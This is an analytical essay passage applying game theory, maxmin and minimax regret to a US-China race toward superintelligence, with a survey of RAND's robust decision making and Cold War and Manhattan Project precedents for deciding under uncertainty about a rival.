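The three games below are symmetric, meaning that both sides face the same payoffs.

| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust game | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the next table, the figure for holding back comes first in each pair.

| Game | Worst payoffs | Largest regrets | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
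|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Race | Race |
| Trust game | 0, 2 | 2, 5 | Race | Hold back |
| Chicken | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | Hold back | Race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a state one unit more than holding back, whatever the rival does. Holding back is therefore dominated, and both minimax regret and maxmin select racing. Two states that follow either rule get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

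In the trust game, also called the stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Under maxmin a state races, because racing yields at least 2 and holding back might yield 0. Under minimax regret it holds back, because racing against a rival that would have held back forgoes 5, while holding back against a racer forgoes only 2. This reverses the running example, in which maxmin favoured the settlement because it guaranteed a share of 50. Here the payoff from holding back depends on the rival doing the same, and maxmin judges that option by its worst case, in which the rival races.

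In Chicken, a race by both sides is the worst outcome for both. Maxmin favors holding back, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1. Minimax regret favors racing, because holding back against a rival that also holds back forgoes 3, while racing against a rival that races forgoes only 1.

Neither rule reliably leads to cooperation. In the trust game, two regret minimisers get 10 each, while two maxmin players get 2 each. In chicken, two regret minimisers both race and get 0 each, while two maxmin players get 3 each. When a regret minimiser plays chicken against a maxmin player, the regret minimiser gets 6 and the maxmin player gets 1, so a state known for using maxmin gives its rival a reason to race.

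### An even chance that the rival races

Call the four payoffs a, b, c and d, in the order of the first table. In a trust game, a is larger than b and d is larger than c. Racing then has a largest regret of a − b, and holding back has one of d − c. Minimax regret holds back when

a − b > d − c, or (a + c)/2 > (b + d)/2.

The left-hand side is the average payoff from holding back against a rival that is equally likely to hold back or race, and the right-hand side is the average payoff from racing against the same rival. The probabilities of one half come from the same arithmetic as the midpoint test. Game theorists call the outcome that passes this test risk-dominant. *Playing it Safe* (2023) equivalently defines the risk-dominant choice in such games as the one that is better for at least half of the beliefs a player might hold about the other. In the trust game above, holding back has the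 higher expected payoff if the rival's chance of holding back exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent, so most beliefs favour it.

The risk-dominant outcome is not always best for both sides. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 5, both sides would still do best by holding back together. But the regret from racing would fall to 1, and a side using minimax regret would race.

Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Suppose the payoffs of 10, 5, 0 and 2 were material gains, and each state valued a gain at its square root. Against a rival equally likely to hold back or race, holding back would then be worth 1.58 on average and racing 1.83, so a state using minimax regret would race. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds something similar in large populations of agents that keep adjusting their choices. When the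 safest outcome and the most rewarding one differ, sufficiently risk-averse agents end up in the safe one and sufficiently risk-seeking agents in the rewarding one. Two governments making a single decision are very different from a large population of learners, but the result is some evidence against assuming that a more cautious state is less likely to race.

### What a state knows about its rival

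An even chance is a strange assumption to make about a rival that a government has studied for decades. It makes more sense when the rival is hard to predict, and some experimental evidence supports it in that case.

In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but the person who made it gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty. Each person gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, and repeating this reasoning leads both to claim $2, the only equilibrium. Maxmin also recommends $2, since any higher claim could earn nothing. Halpern and Pass report an experiment in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies. The best-performing claim was $97, which earned $85.09 on average, and the worst was $2, which earned $3.92. Minimax regret selects $97 when it is applied twice, the second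 time only to the claims that survived the first.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that a traveller who knew the other would claim $97 should claim $96. Likewise, in chicken, a state that knew its rival followed minimax regret would expect the rival to race, and should hold back to get 1 instead of 0. But if both states reasoned this way, both would hold back, and each would then do better by racing. To avoid this circular reasoning, Halpern and Pass have each player first minimise regret while assuming nothing about the other, and use theories about the other's reasoning only to break ties. This game of chicken has no tie, so both states still race.

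Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, consider a player who has some knowledge of what the other will do. The player believes that the other will behave as expected with probability 1 − ε, and considers any behaviour possible with probability ε. Suppose that in the trust game a state expects its rival to hold back. In the worst case consistent with this belief, holding back yields 10(1 − ε) and racing yields 5(1 − ε) + 2ε. Maxmin therefore holds back if ε is below 5/7, which means the state is sure that the chance of its rival holding back is above 2/7.

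Better information about the rival can therefore lead both rules to the same choice in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference, because racing is better whatever the rival does. In chicken it can do harm, because a state should race once it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 25 per cent.

### When the rival can see and react

The analysis so far assumes that the two sides choose at the same moment. If each can watch the other and respond in time, some outcomes can no longer occur. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival matches whatever the state does, the state gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing was the better choice in the table of fixed futures because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, but the state can never get 4 against a rival that matches it.

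Detection is never certain, so suppose there is a probability d that a state racing in secret is caught in time for the rival to race too. Its expected payoff is then 4 − 3d, and d only has to be above one third for this to be less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. If racing alone were worth 100 instead of 4, d would have to be above about 98 per cent. The size of the winner's advantage therefore matters even more when the rival can react.

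In chicken, a state gains by committing to race first if its rival can see the commitment, because the rival then does better by holding back. This gives the state a payoff of 6. A government that believed it was in this game might announce a crash programme as publicly as possible.

### Which game the AI race is

People who say that no country can risk stopping usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, even if they don't use the term. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The RAND study described in the first section refers to the game in its title, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon).

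The racing behavior of leading companies and governments is weak evidence about the game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares inferring the game from this behavior to watching champions play chess aggressively and concluding that they must be in a tournament. She argues that going fast may be a bad idea even for a selfish competitor, and that people can be mistaken about this.

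*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the two main assumptions behind the case for racing but argues that they count against it. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to secure their own survival. If both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Good security would not remove this danger, because a rival that cannot keep pace by stealing the technology has more reason to attack. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would hold so much power that democracy at home might not survive.

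Each side would therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, and would race only if it expected the other to. The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 1 if both race. Maxmin still favours racing, because the worst payoff is 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. Minimax regret favours holding back, because the largest regret is 8 from racing and 1 from holding back. Anyone who maximises expected payoff should hold back if the chance that the rival does the same is above one in nine. This supports the paper's claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

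The result depends most on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone, which is only one unit below the payoff for a mutual race, although the paper counts being at an adversary's mercy among a state's worst cases. If holding back alone were worth −100 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the state would need to be 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and minimax regret would favour racing. A defender of the paper could answer that a mutual race is nearly as bad, because it brings war or loss of control. The disagreement is therefore about how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race together, which advocates on either side rarely estimate.

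*The Manhattan Trap* also describes a case in which even a state that fears extinction would build superintelligence. The state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But American restraint or a treaty could lower the 20 per cent, and if the figure fell below 10 per cent, the same state would not build.

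### How the risk of losing control decides the game

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how one game turns into another as the risk rises. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Winning is worth 1 and losing −1, and if both race, each has an even chance. The winner loses control of its system with probability p, in which case both sides suffer a disaster m times as bad as winning is good. Racing against a racer is always better than holding back alone, by 1 − p. Racing against a rival that holds back yields (1 − p) − pm, which is negative when

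p > 1/(1 + m).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a trust game above it. The threshold is 10 per cent if the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable if the disaster is more than nine times as bad as victory is good.

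A stable agreement is still not one that either rule would choose. The regret from holding back is 1 − p and the regret from racing is pm − (1 − p), so minimax regret holds back only when

p > 2/(2 + m).

The next table sets m at 9.

| Risk of losing control | Payoff from racing alone | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back | Minimax regret | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough | Race | Race |
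| 15 per cent | −0.5 | Trust game | 63 per cent | Race | Race |
| 20 per cent | −1 | Trust game | 44 per cent | Hold back | Race |
| 30 per cent | −2 | Trust game | 26 per cent | Hold back | Race |

Maxmin favors racing at every risk of disaster short of certainty, because the worst outcome for a racer is a mutual race, and holding back alone is always slightly worse. This result depends on including the risk of disaster in the payoffs. If loss of control is a separate possible future, as in the earlier tables, both options have a worst payoff of −9, since the rival could cause the disaster by itself, and maxmin ranks them equally.

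The post correctly points out that the threshold between the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of a Chinese victory can never turn the trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear raises the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, a state facing a 30 per cent risk would need to be 51 per cent sure of this instead of 26 per cent. Minimax regret would also favour racing again, because racing's maximum regret would be 2.0, against 2.1 for holding back. Hawks who stress how bad losing would be therefore have a real argument, though it concerns trust and not the structure of the game.

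The post also assumes that the first superintelligence decides the outcome, so only the winner's mistakes matter. In the discussion below it, the author accepts that if a loser's system could also cause the disaster, then above some level of risk each side would prefer to hold back whatever the other did. Minimax regret and maxmin would then both recommend holding back.

### Four cases for unequal rivals

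The United States and China are unlikely to be equally advanced in AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race in which one state is ahead and finds four cases, which depend on the size of the lead and on how bad a catastrophe would be (C). In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both race and one in which both pause. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

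In this model, a state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Between equal rivals, when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a racer beats a pausing rival about 82 per cent of the time. Under these conditions, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if C is above the earlier threshold of 1.59, but it will pause while its rival races only if C is above 8.86. The paper assumes that states maximise expected payoff, but its formulas can also be used to apply minimax regret and maxmin to a state that has no idea what its rival will do.

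| Cost of catastrophe, C | Case for equal rivals | Minimax regret | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Preemption | Race | Race |
| 1.59 to 2.92 | Trust | Race | Race |
| 2.92 to 8.86 | Trust | Pause | Race |
| Above 8.86 | Safe Harmony | Pause | Pause |

A state using minimax regret pauses over most of the range in which lack of trust is the obstacle, while a state using maxmin pauses only where it would do so whatever its rival did. A pause in this model means developing with maximum safety, which is less than a settlement because one side still wins in the end.

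Subversion requires a gap between the two sides. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both sides made the same choice, and C is 2. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader still wins 67 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. The leader does better by pausing whatever the follower does. The follower does better by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent against a leader that pauses. Since each side has one option that is better in every case, minimax regret and maxmin give the same answer as expected payoff. If this picture is right, the leading state can gain from slowing down without a treaty, and it is the follower that needs persuading. The follower would pause alongside the leader only if C were above 3.66.

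*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, whose members developed the model, says it does not predict a pause. They take current investment and rhetoric as a sign that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. But they expect the perceived cost of losing control to keep rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Polls and institutes are only indirect evidence of a head of government's private estimate of C.

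A reader commenting on the essay objected that the race is mostly an American idea, and that Chinese policy documents emphasise spreading cheap models and using AI in industry. A comment is weak evidence about Chinese strategy, but if it were right, the United States would face a rival that was likely to hold back anyway. The American choice would then depend only on whether winning alone was better than mutual restraint. The United States would race under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and hold back under the trust game payoffs.

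### Whether either side could check

Most of these arguments for restraint face the same practical problem of how each side would know what the other was doing. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on research about why arms control is rare. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without exposing its defences. Treaties work best when inspectors can tell the forbidden technology from civilian technology, and when it isn't widely used in the economy and the armed forces. The paper argues that AI in general meets neither condition, but that a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add further checks.

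That argument dates from December 2024 and depends on training needing a lot of computing power at a few sites. The paper notes that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Drexler observes that new algorithms keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power, which suggests this is a serious possibility, and satellites cannot detect better training methods.

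Hunter Ash, one of the sceptics quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, goes further and argues that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. He says that nuclear deterrence worked because a country could build weapons without firing them, whereas building superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so a state that discovers a secret project after it succeeds has nothing left to retaliate with. The post replies that 50 per cent is the threshold only if doom is no worse than victory is good. This addresses his number but not his point about timing, which is a claim that d, the chance of catching a cheat in time, is low. Aschenbrenner makes the same claim when he says that "breakout" would be too easy. The post grants that verification and assurance are the hard part, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* accepts that a lack of verification could prevent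 a moratorium even when both states want one.

As far as the public record shows, the American and Chinese governments had not taken up this problem in their talks by late 2026. VOA reported in November that their leaders had agreed on human control of military superintelligence. That commitment covers how armed forces use these systems and does not by itself stop either country from building them. Neither Trump's remarks at the Shenzhen summit nor Clayton's rejection of a pause suggested that a wider agreement was close.

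Statements like these affect the choice even if they are partly bluster. In a trust game, a Chinese government that hears them should think the United States less likely to hold back, and if that likelihood falls far enough, it should race even if it would much prefer an agreement. American officials who cite Chinese plans are reasoning the same way about China. The tools for pacing that the computer scientists' open letter asked for could help, because work on ways to check what a rival is building can begin before either government has promised to stop.

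## Regret reasoning in defence planning

American officials who cite Chinese plans face uncertainty about a rival, as some of their predecessors did. In the 1940s and 1950s, governments had to guess how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb and how many missiles the Soviet Union had built. Many people argued that wasting effort would be a smaller mistake than being caught unprepared. Defence analysts have also calculated regret, by listing possible futures and measuring how far each plan falls short of the best plan for each future. The informal argument is similar but usually lacks both the list and the measurements.

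### From combat simulations to robust decision making

RAND was studying rules for choosing without probabilities as early as 1951, when Milnor wrote a memorandum on them, but much of its military work still relied on prediction. In the early 1980s it put great effort into computer simulations of combat, meant to forecast campaigns and guide weapons purchases. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force needed weeks to get there, and everybody knew which forces each side had. RAND researchers who distrusted the simulations challenged the advocates of the models to predict the war. The advocates declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight, not predictions.

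Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, proposed in 1993 that a model too uncertain to predict anything could still be useful if analysts ran it under many assumptions and looked at the whole set of results. RAND had also developed a way of testing the US Army's plans after the Cold War by searching each written plan for assumptions that would make it fail if they were wrong. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes combined these ideas in the early 2000s into robust decision making (RDM). David Groves later worked with Lempert on ways to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Davis (2012) reviews two decades of RAND's national-security analysis and describes a gradual change in how its analysts dealt with deep uncertainty.

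RDM takes its measures from older rules, including maxmin and minimax regret, but it does not start from axioms, so its connection with Milnor is fairly loose. It also draws on the economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. In the running example, Hurwicz's rule favours racing once the weight on the best payoff exceeds 4/9.

In a robust decision making (RDM) analysis, decision-makers first state their goals, their options and what they are unsure of, and analysts build or borrow a model that connects them. The analysts run the model over many futures, often hundreds or thousands, and record how each plan performs in each one, often measured by regret. Statistical algorithms then search the results for the few conditions that best separate the futures where a plan meets its goals from those where it fails. The analysts and decision-makers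 revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

The revised plan is often adaptive, with an action to take now, a trend to watch and a response if the trend goes the wrong way. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that the model in RDM does not have to describe a best-estimate future. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) adds that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

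### How this differs from minimax regret

A small version of the racing problem shows the difference. Suppose racing succeeds if the state's lead over its rival is at least as long as the time it needs to make its system safe, and fails otherwise. The lead and the safety time could each be any whole number of months from 0 to 24, which gives 625 possible futures. As before, racing yields 100 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, while settling yields 50.

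Racing is the better choice in 325 of the futures and settling in the other 300. The largest regrets are the same as with two futures, so minimax regret still favours racing. An RDM analyst would also report that racing fails in the futures where the safety work takes longer than the lead lasts. A government could use that finding to decide what it should try to find out, which it couldn't do from a ranking of the two options alone.

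To compare plans, RDM commonly counts the futures in which each one does well, for instance those in which its regret is below 20. By this count, racing is slightly ahead, 325 to 300. If the safety work could take up to 48 months, racing does well in 325 of the 1,225 futures and settling in 900. The count then strongly favours settling, but minimax regret still favours racing because the largest regrets have not changed.

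Counting futures stops one extreme case from deciding the result, but the count depends on which values someone chose, such as 24 or 48 months. Counting each combination once also comes close to treating them all as equally likely. Analysts who use RDM can reduce this problem by asking which sets of probabilities would favour each plan, and they generally present the results as trade-offs instead of a final ranking.

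The other difference is that minimax regret is a rule for choosing from a fixed set of plans, whereas an RDM analyst who finds that each of the two plans fails in some scenario will look for a third. For example, the state could settle but keep the chips and staff it would need to resume racing, and watch for signs that the race has become winnable.

| Plan | Payoff if the lead covers the safety work | Payoff if it does not | Largest regret |
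|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Settle | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Settle, but stay ready to race | 70 | 45 | 30 |

With these assumed payoffs, the new plan falls at most 30 short of the best option in any future. Maxmin still favours the plain settlement, whose worst payoff is 50, compared with 45 for the new plan. The figure of 70 is generous if a lead is hard to recover once given up. The rival might also see the preparations as evidence that the state intended to break the agreement, which could reduce the payoff by more than the 5 assumed here.

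### Choosing which munitions to buy

RAND has tried the method on weapons purchases. Loeb (2005), in a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, criticised American planners for deciding how many precision-guided munitions to buy by predicting demand from a few specific war scenarios. The planners did not make cost an integral part of the analysis, so they could not easily see what they gave up by choosing one mix over another.

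In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied robust decision making (RDM) to the mix of air-launched munitions. One part of their model allocated weapons to targets, and the other generated many thousands of possible futures, each a twenty-year series of military campaigns. Each plan they tested specified the mix of weapon types to aim for and how to replace the stocks used up in each campaign.

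Lempert and his co-authors started with a broad range of weapon mixes, used the results to design others that might be more robust, and tested these against many futures. They then examined how a strategy called "Big+Deter-Mixed" performed in a moderate and an extreme scenario that they had identified as exposing weaknesses. They found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. Its success depended on the rules for replenishing stocks after each campaign as well as on the mix of weapons.

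The study was a proof of concept, so it does not show that the Pentagon would have bought better weapons by using the method. Three years later, *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman et al., 2019) highlighted RDM as a suitable method for planning the US Air Force's future capabilities. RAND has also published a chapter arguing that national-security institutions should organise their analysis around robustness and decision support instead of forecasting.

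Munitions are easier to analyse than AI because analysts can estimate how many weapons of each type it takes to destroy a target, and a state that runs short in one campaign can buy more before the next. Nobody has a comparable model of how a lead in AI turns into power. The finding about replenishment might still carry over in a modest way, since a settlement's success could depend as much on what each side does after a suspected violation as on the shares they agree at the start.

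### Regret in AI policy

The use of these methods in AI policy seems to be at an early stage. A post on the LessWrong forum, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that would perform well in almost all of them, because predicting the one to three most likely scenarios is often futile. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) instead surveyed 24 American experts using the Delphi method, which usually lets experts revise their answers after seeing those of others. This method can identify promising policies, but it does not test them against a range of simulated futures.

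Policy advice uses "regret" more loosely. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds to an open letter in which AI company employees called on governments to pace frontier AI. In policy writing, a "low-regret" measure is usually one whose benefits would outweigh its drawbacks in most plausible futures. Looking for such measures is close to what an RDM analyst does, and it is a sensible way to find policies that people on both sides of the pacing debate could support. But it helps little in choosing between racing and settling, since both can lead to large regrets.

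### The Manhattan Project

The best-known precedent for a race is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a 2024 recommendation to Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The original Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a German atomic bomb. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The following year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. They argued that no shelter would protect a large population, and that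 the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one.

The Allied case for building an atomic bomb in the Second World War fits minimax regret, because building a bomb that turned out to be unnecessary would waste money, whereas failing to build one that was needed could mean defeat. It fits maxmin equally well, since the worst outcome was a German bomb with no Allied bomb to counter it. Nobody expected to reach a settlement with Nazi Germany during the war, so the project is a precedent for racing when a rival will not hold back, but it doesn't show which rule to use when a settlement is available.

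Germany was far behind. Its army had concluded by early 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American weapons, soon after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944 that the Allies might use the bomb against Japan, and the first test took place in July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

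The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $300 billion that the United States spent on the war. If a German bomb would have done damage equal to that spending, and an American bomb would have prevented it, the project was worth its cost as long as the chance of a German bomb was above about 0.7 per cent. Nobody in 1941 could reasonably have put the chance below that.

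That calculation justifies starting the project, but it stopped applying once the Allies knew that Germany's had failed. The case for continuing then had to rest on Japan and the Soviet Union. The bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945, and historians still disagree about how far they hastened Japan's surrender. The project also gave the United States a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but it lasted only four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using an American design obtained by its spies. A state racing for a decisive lead would have been disappointed, although the Americans had begun with the narrower aim of not being second.

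### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a panel set up by President Eisenhower, and first led by RAND's board chairman, Rowan Gaither, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on their bases. Over the next year, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

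Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap. U-2 spy flights had found little sign of large-scale Soviet missile deployment, but they had covered only part of the country, and he could not publish the evidence without revealing the flights. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

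The cost of the mistaken fear is hard to estimate because the United States would have built some of the missiles anyway. Eisenhower had already started the two main programmes, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. Kennedy's administration accelerated both in early 1961, even though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. The build-up ended with 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

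Some of this spending was useful even without a missile gap. Missiles in hardened silos or under the sea were much harder to destroy than bombers on runways, whose vulnerability had worried the Gaither panel. The size of the force is harder to justify. Many historians think the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for its nuclear inferiority, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

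In a September 1967 speech, McNamara said that the Soviet Union had very few missiles in 1961 but had the industry to build many more. Planners had to prepare for the worst plausible case, he said, so the United States built up its own arsenal as insurance. He said it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He also argued that each side's build-up provoked the other's.

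### When insurance is a good defence

McNamara's argument is the natural defence of both programmes. A homeowner was not wrong to buy insurance just because the house never burned down, and a government should judge a precaution by what it could have known at the time. Minimax regret also judges a choice by what might happen, so a small regret in the actual outcome is not evidence for or against the rule. If the chance of a German bomb had been one in five, the project could still have been justified, even though there would probably have been no German bomb.

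But the same defence could excuse any spending against any imaginable danger. It is useful only with some test for when a particular precaution costs too much. The Manhattan Project is easy to justify on the odds as they looked in 1941. The missile build-up is harder to justify, because the satellites that could correct the estimates were already working when Kennedy accelerated it. Waiting for more photographs would have left the United States with a smaller force for some months, when the Soviet force was also small.

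Military preparation can also make a rival's build-up more likely, whereas insurance does not usually make a fire more likely. Suppose that facing a large rival force would mean a loss of 100 for an unprepared state and 30 for a prepared one, and that preparing adds a loss of 10 whether or not the rival builds the force. If the chance that the rival builds it is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 16 with preparation and 20 without, so the state should prepare. If preparing raises that chance to 60 per cent, the expected loss with preparation becomes 28, and the state should not prepare.

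Minimax regret favours preparing in both cases, because the regret of preparing needlessly is 10 and the regret of being unprepared is 60, however the rival reacts. Anderson and Zachary warn that a planning decision can make the future that suits it more likely. For example, if a state builds up its arms and its rival responds by doing the same, the first state's officials will think they have been proved right, even though their decision may have caused the threat.

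Both programmes also continued after the original fear had gone. Organisations had formed around them and other uses had appeared. A government that raced for AI as insurance could reduce this danger by deciding at the start what evidence would make it stop, much as an adaptive plan in RDM specifies what to watch and how to respond. Such a public commitment would be hard to keep, but without one the government may never have to ask whether its original reason still holds.

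### How far the two cases apply to AI

Two cases cannot establish how often such fears are wrong, especially when they are famous partly because the fears were wrong. In other cases, governments underestimated the threat or could not confirm it. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one within weeks. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to develop them. Western governments could confirm this only after a leading scientist defected in 1989.

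AI is also harder to monitor than missiles, because satellites could count launchers but cannot detect better algorithms. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that the argument for racing depends on superintelligence resembling the atomic bomb, a single development that suddenly shifts the balance of power. AI may instead develop more like missile forces, which grew in steps that a rival could match.

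The risk of an accident also differs. In 1942, some of the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated how much energy the burning gas would lose and concluded that this could not happen. Researchers have no comparable calculation for loss of control over advanced AI, and the typical estimate of that risk in the large survey was 5 per cent. In the earlier example, a payoff below 0 for loss of control was enough to make minimax regret favour settling, so a precedent that includes no such outcome is a poor guide.

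The biological weapons treaty may be the closest parallel to a broken settlement on AI. The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale for more than fifteen years without being caught, which supports Aschenbrenner's doubts about verification. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, but it lost little because biological weapons did not give the Soviet Union a decisive lead and American nuclear forces still deterred an attack. If superintelligence did give a cheating state a decisive lead, the same failure to detect cheating would leave the other side with no way to recover.
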